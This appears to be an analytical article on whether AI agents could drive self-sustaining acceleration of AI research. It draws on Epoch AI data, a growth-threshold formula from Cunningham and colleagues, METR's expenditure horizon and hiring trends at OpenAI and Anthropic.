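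Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November the organisation tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Epoch AI studies AI and does not train frontier models, so this is only a rough guide to what agents can do at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Bottlenecks can move, though. Colleagues at OpenAI report that agents are very good at troubleshooting its research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with failing experiments have seen attendance decline in 2026, and one has stopped holding them so it can work on other improvements. The need for human code reviewers may also decline, so a shortage of them in 2026 is weak evidence that companies will need many more in 2028.

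Epoch AI also looked at 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. AI judges estimated how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 percent of the contributors' days contained work estimated at more than 24 hours, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The estimates are also for software engineering, which is easier to hand over to AI than choosing what to research.

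Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a much more extreme scenario. As The Decoder describes it, people still control the direction while companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Under the formula above, agents would have to do 99 or 99.9 percent of the work and supply at least 99 or 999 workdays for each human workday. If agents were in surplus, human labour would still be the limiting input, however productive each person was, so a company of 110 would do 10 percent more work than a company of 100.

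Spending offers another test. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its research budget optimally, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity, the percentage rise in research effort from 1 percent more of that input. If people were becoming a minor input, their share of costs should fall. Anthropic's personnel expenses rose nearly sixfold in the year to the first half of 2026, while Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute spending grows about 4x a year. This is only weak evidence that people are scarce, because the personnel figure includes sales staff and stock awards that rise with the company's valuation.

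Cunningham and colleagues suggest a survey that could test the question more directly by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

### Could progress accelerate without more people?

Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress in AI that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Short of that point, a company that stopped adding people and compute would see its percentage rate of progress fall, so hiring forecasts would still matter. The condition is:

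r × u × c > 1

Here r is the returns to research effort, u is how much research effort rises when AI becomes one unit more capable, and c is how much capability rises with software efficiency. Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

They set r at 1 because software efficiency had been tripling every year and they assume research inputs had too. They put c at about 6.5, meaning the index gains 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7. So u has to exceed 1/6.5, which means each additional point on the index must make AI research at least about 15 percent more productive.

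Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which works out to ln(4)/16, or about 0.09 per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of about 11-fold over those 16 points.

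Even 9 percent is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gain, and because faster engineers do not speed up the computers that run their experiments. If salaries were a third of research costs, roughly the share in an estimate they cite for model training, a fourfold gain in labour productivity would raise total research effort by about 60 percent, or 3 percent per point. They conclude that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be strengthening, and they do not rule out such acceleration in the near future.

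The threshold depends on past hiring. The tripling of human labour is based on total staff at frontier companies, which grew 2x to 3x a year, though the paper acknowledges that headcount is not the same as researchers. If people and compute each received half of research spending, compute tripled every year, and research staff grew only 1.5x a year, then research inputs grew about 2.1x a year, r rises to 1.46, and the threshold falls to between 10 and 11 percent. Overestimating past growth in research staff therefore makes self-sustaining acceleration look further away than it is.

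Other inputs could move the threshold as much. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that software efficiency is growing tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent if research inputs still tripled. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research inputs may therefore be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower r and raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because nobody outside the companies knows how those companies divide their research spending. Given this uncertainty, the gap between 9 and 15 percent is too small to be confident about.

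An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from a process that agents can improve, and half from one they cannot. Even if agents made the first process free, that would only halve the cost of training, and the acceleration would stop until someone improved the second process.

### Whether companies will hire fewer researchers

AI agents could increase or decrease the hiring of researchers. If agents can do a fraction f of the work and people are the bottleneck, one more researcher lets a company complete 1/(1−f) more workdays of research each day. That is 1.35 workdays if agents can do 26 percent of the work and 10 if they can do 90 percent, so better agents make each hire more valuable. Once agents can do nearly all the work, an extra researcher adds about one workday each day and has to compete with agents on price.

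METR (2026) proposes measuring that competition by an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents at improving something. METR illustrated the method with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and estimated that each further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. If the horizon kept rising, companies would have reason to give agents larger optimisation projects and perhaps to hire fewer people for them.

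The companies' own statements are less specific about hiring. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but does not forecast how many human researchers it will then employ. Anthropic's scenario of 100-person companies describes what a small staff could accomplish, without predicting that Anthropic will shrink to that size. Anthropic's total headcount was still growing about 2.7x a year in September 2026.

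Few of the openings that Epoch AI counted at OpenAI and Anthropic in March 2026 were in research. The boom in sales hiring is a simpler explanation for this than AI agents. Agents are an unlikely cause, at least at OpenAI, because its median researcher had used them only modestly at the start of the year.
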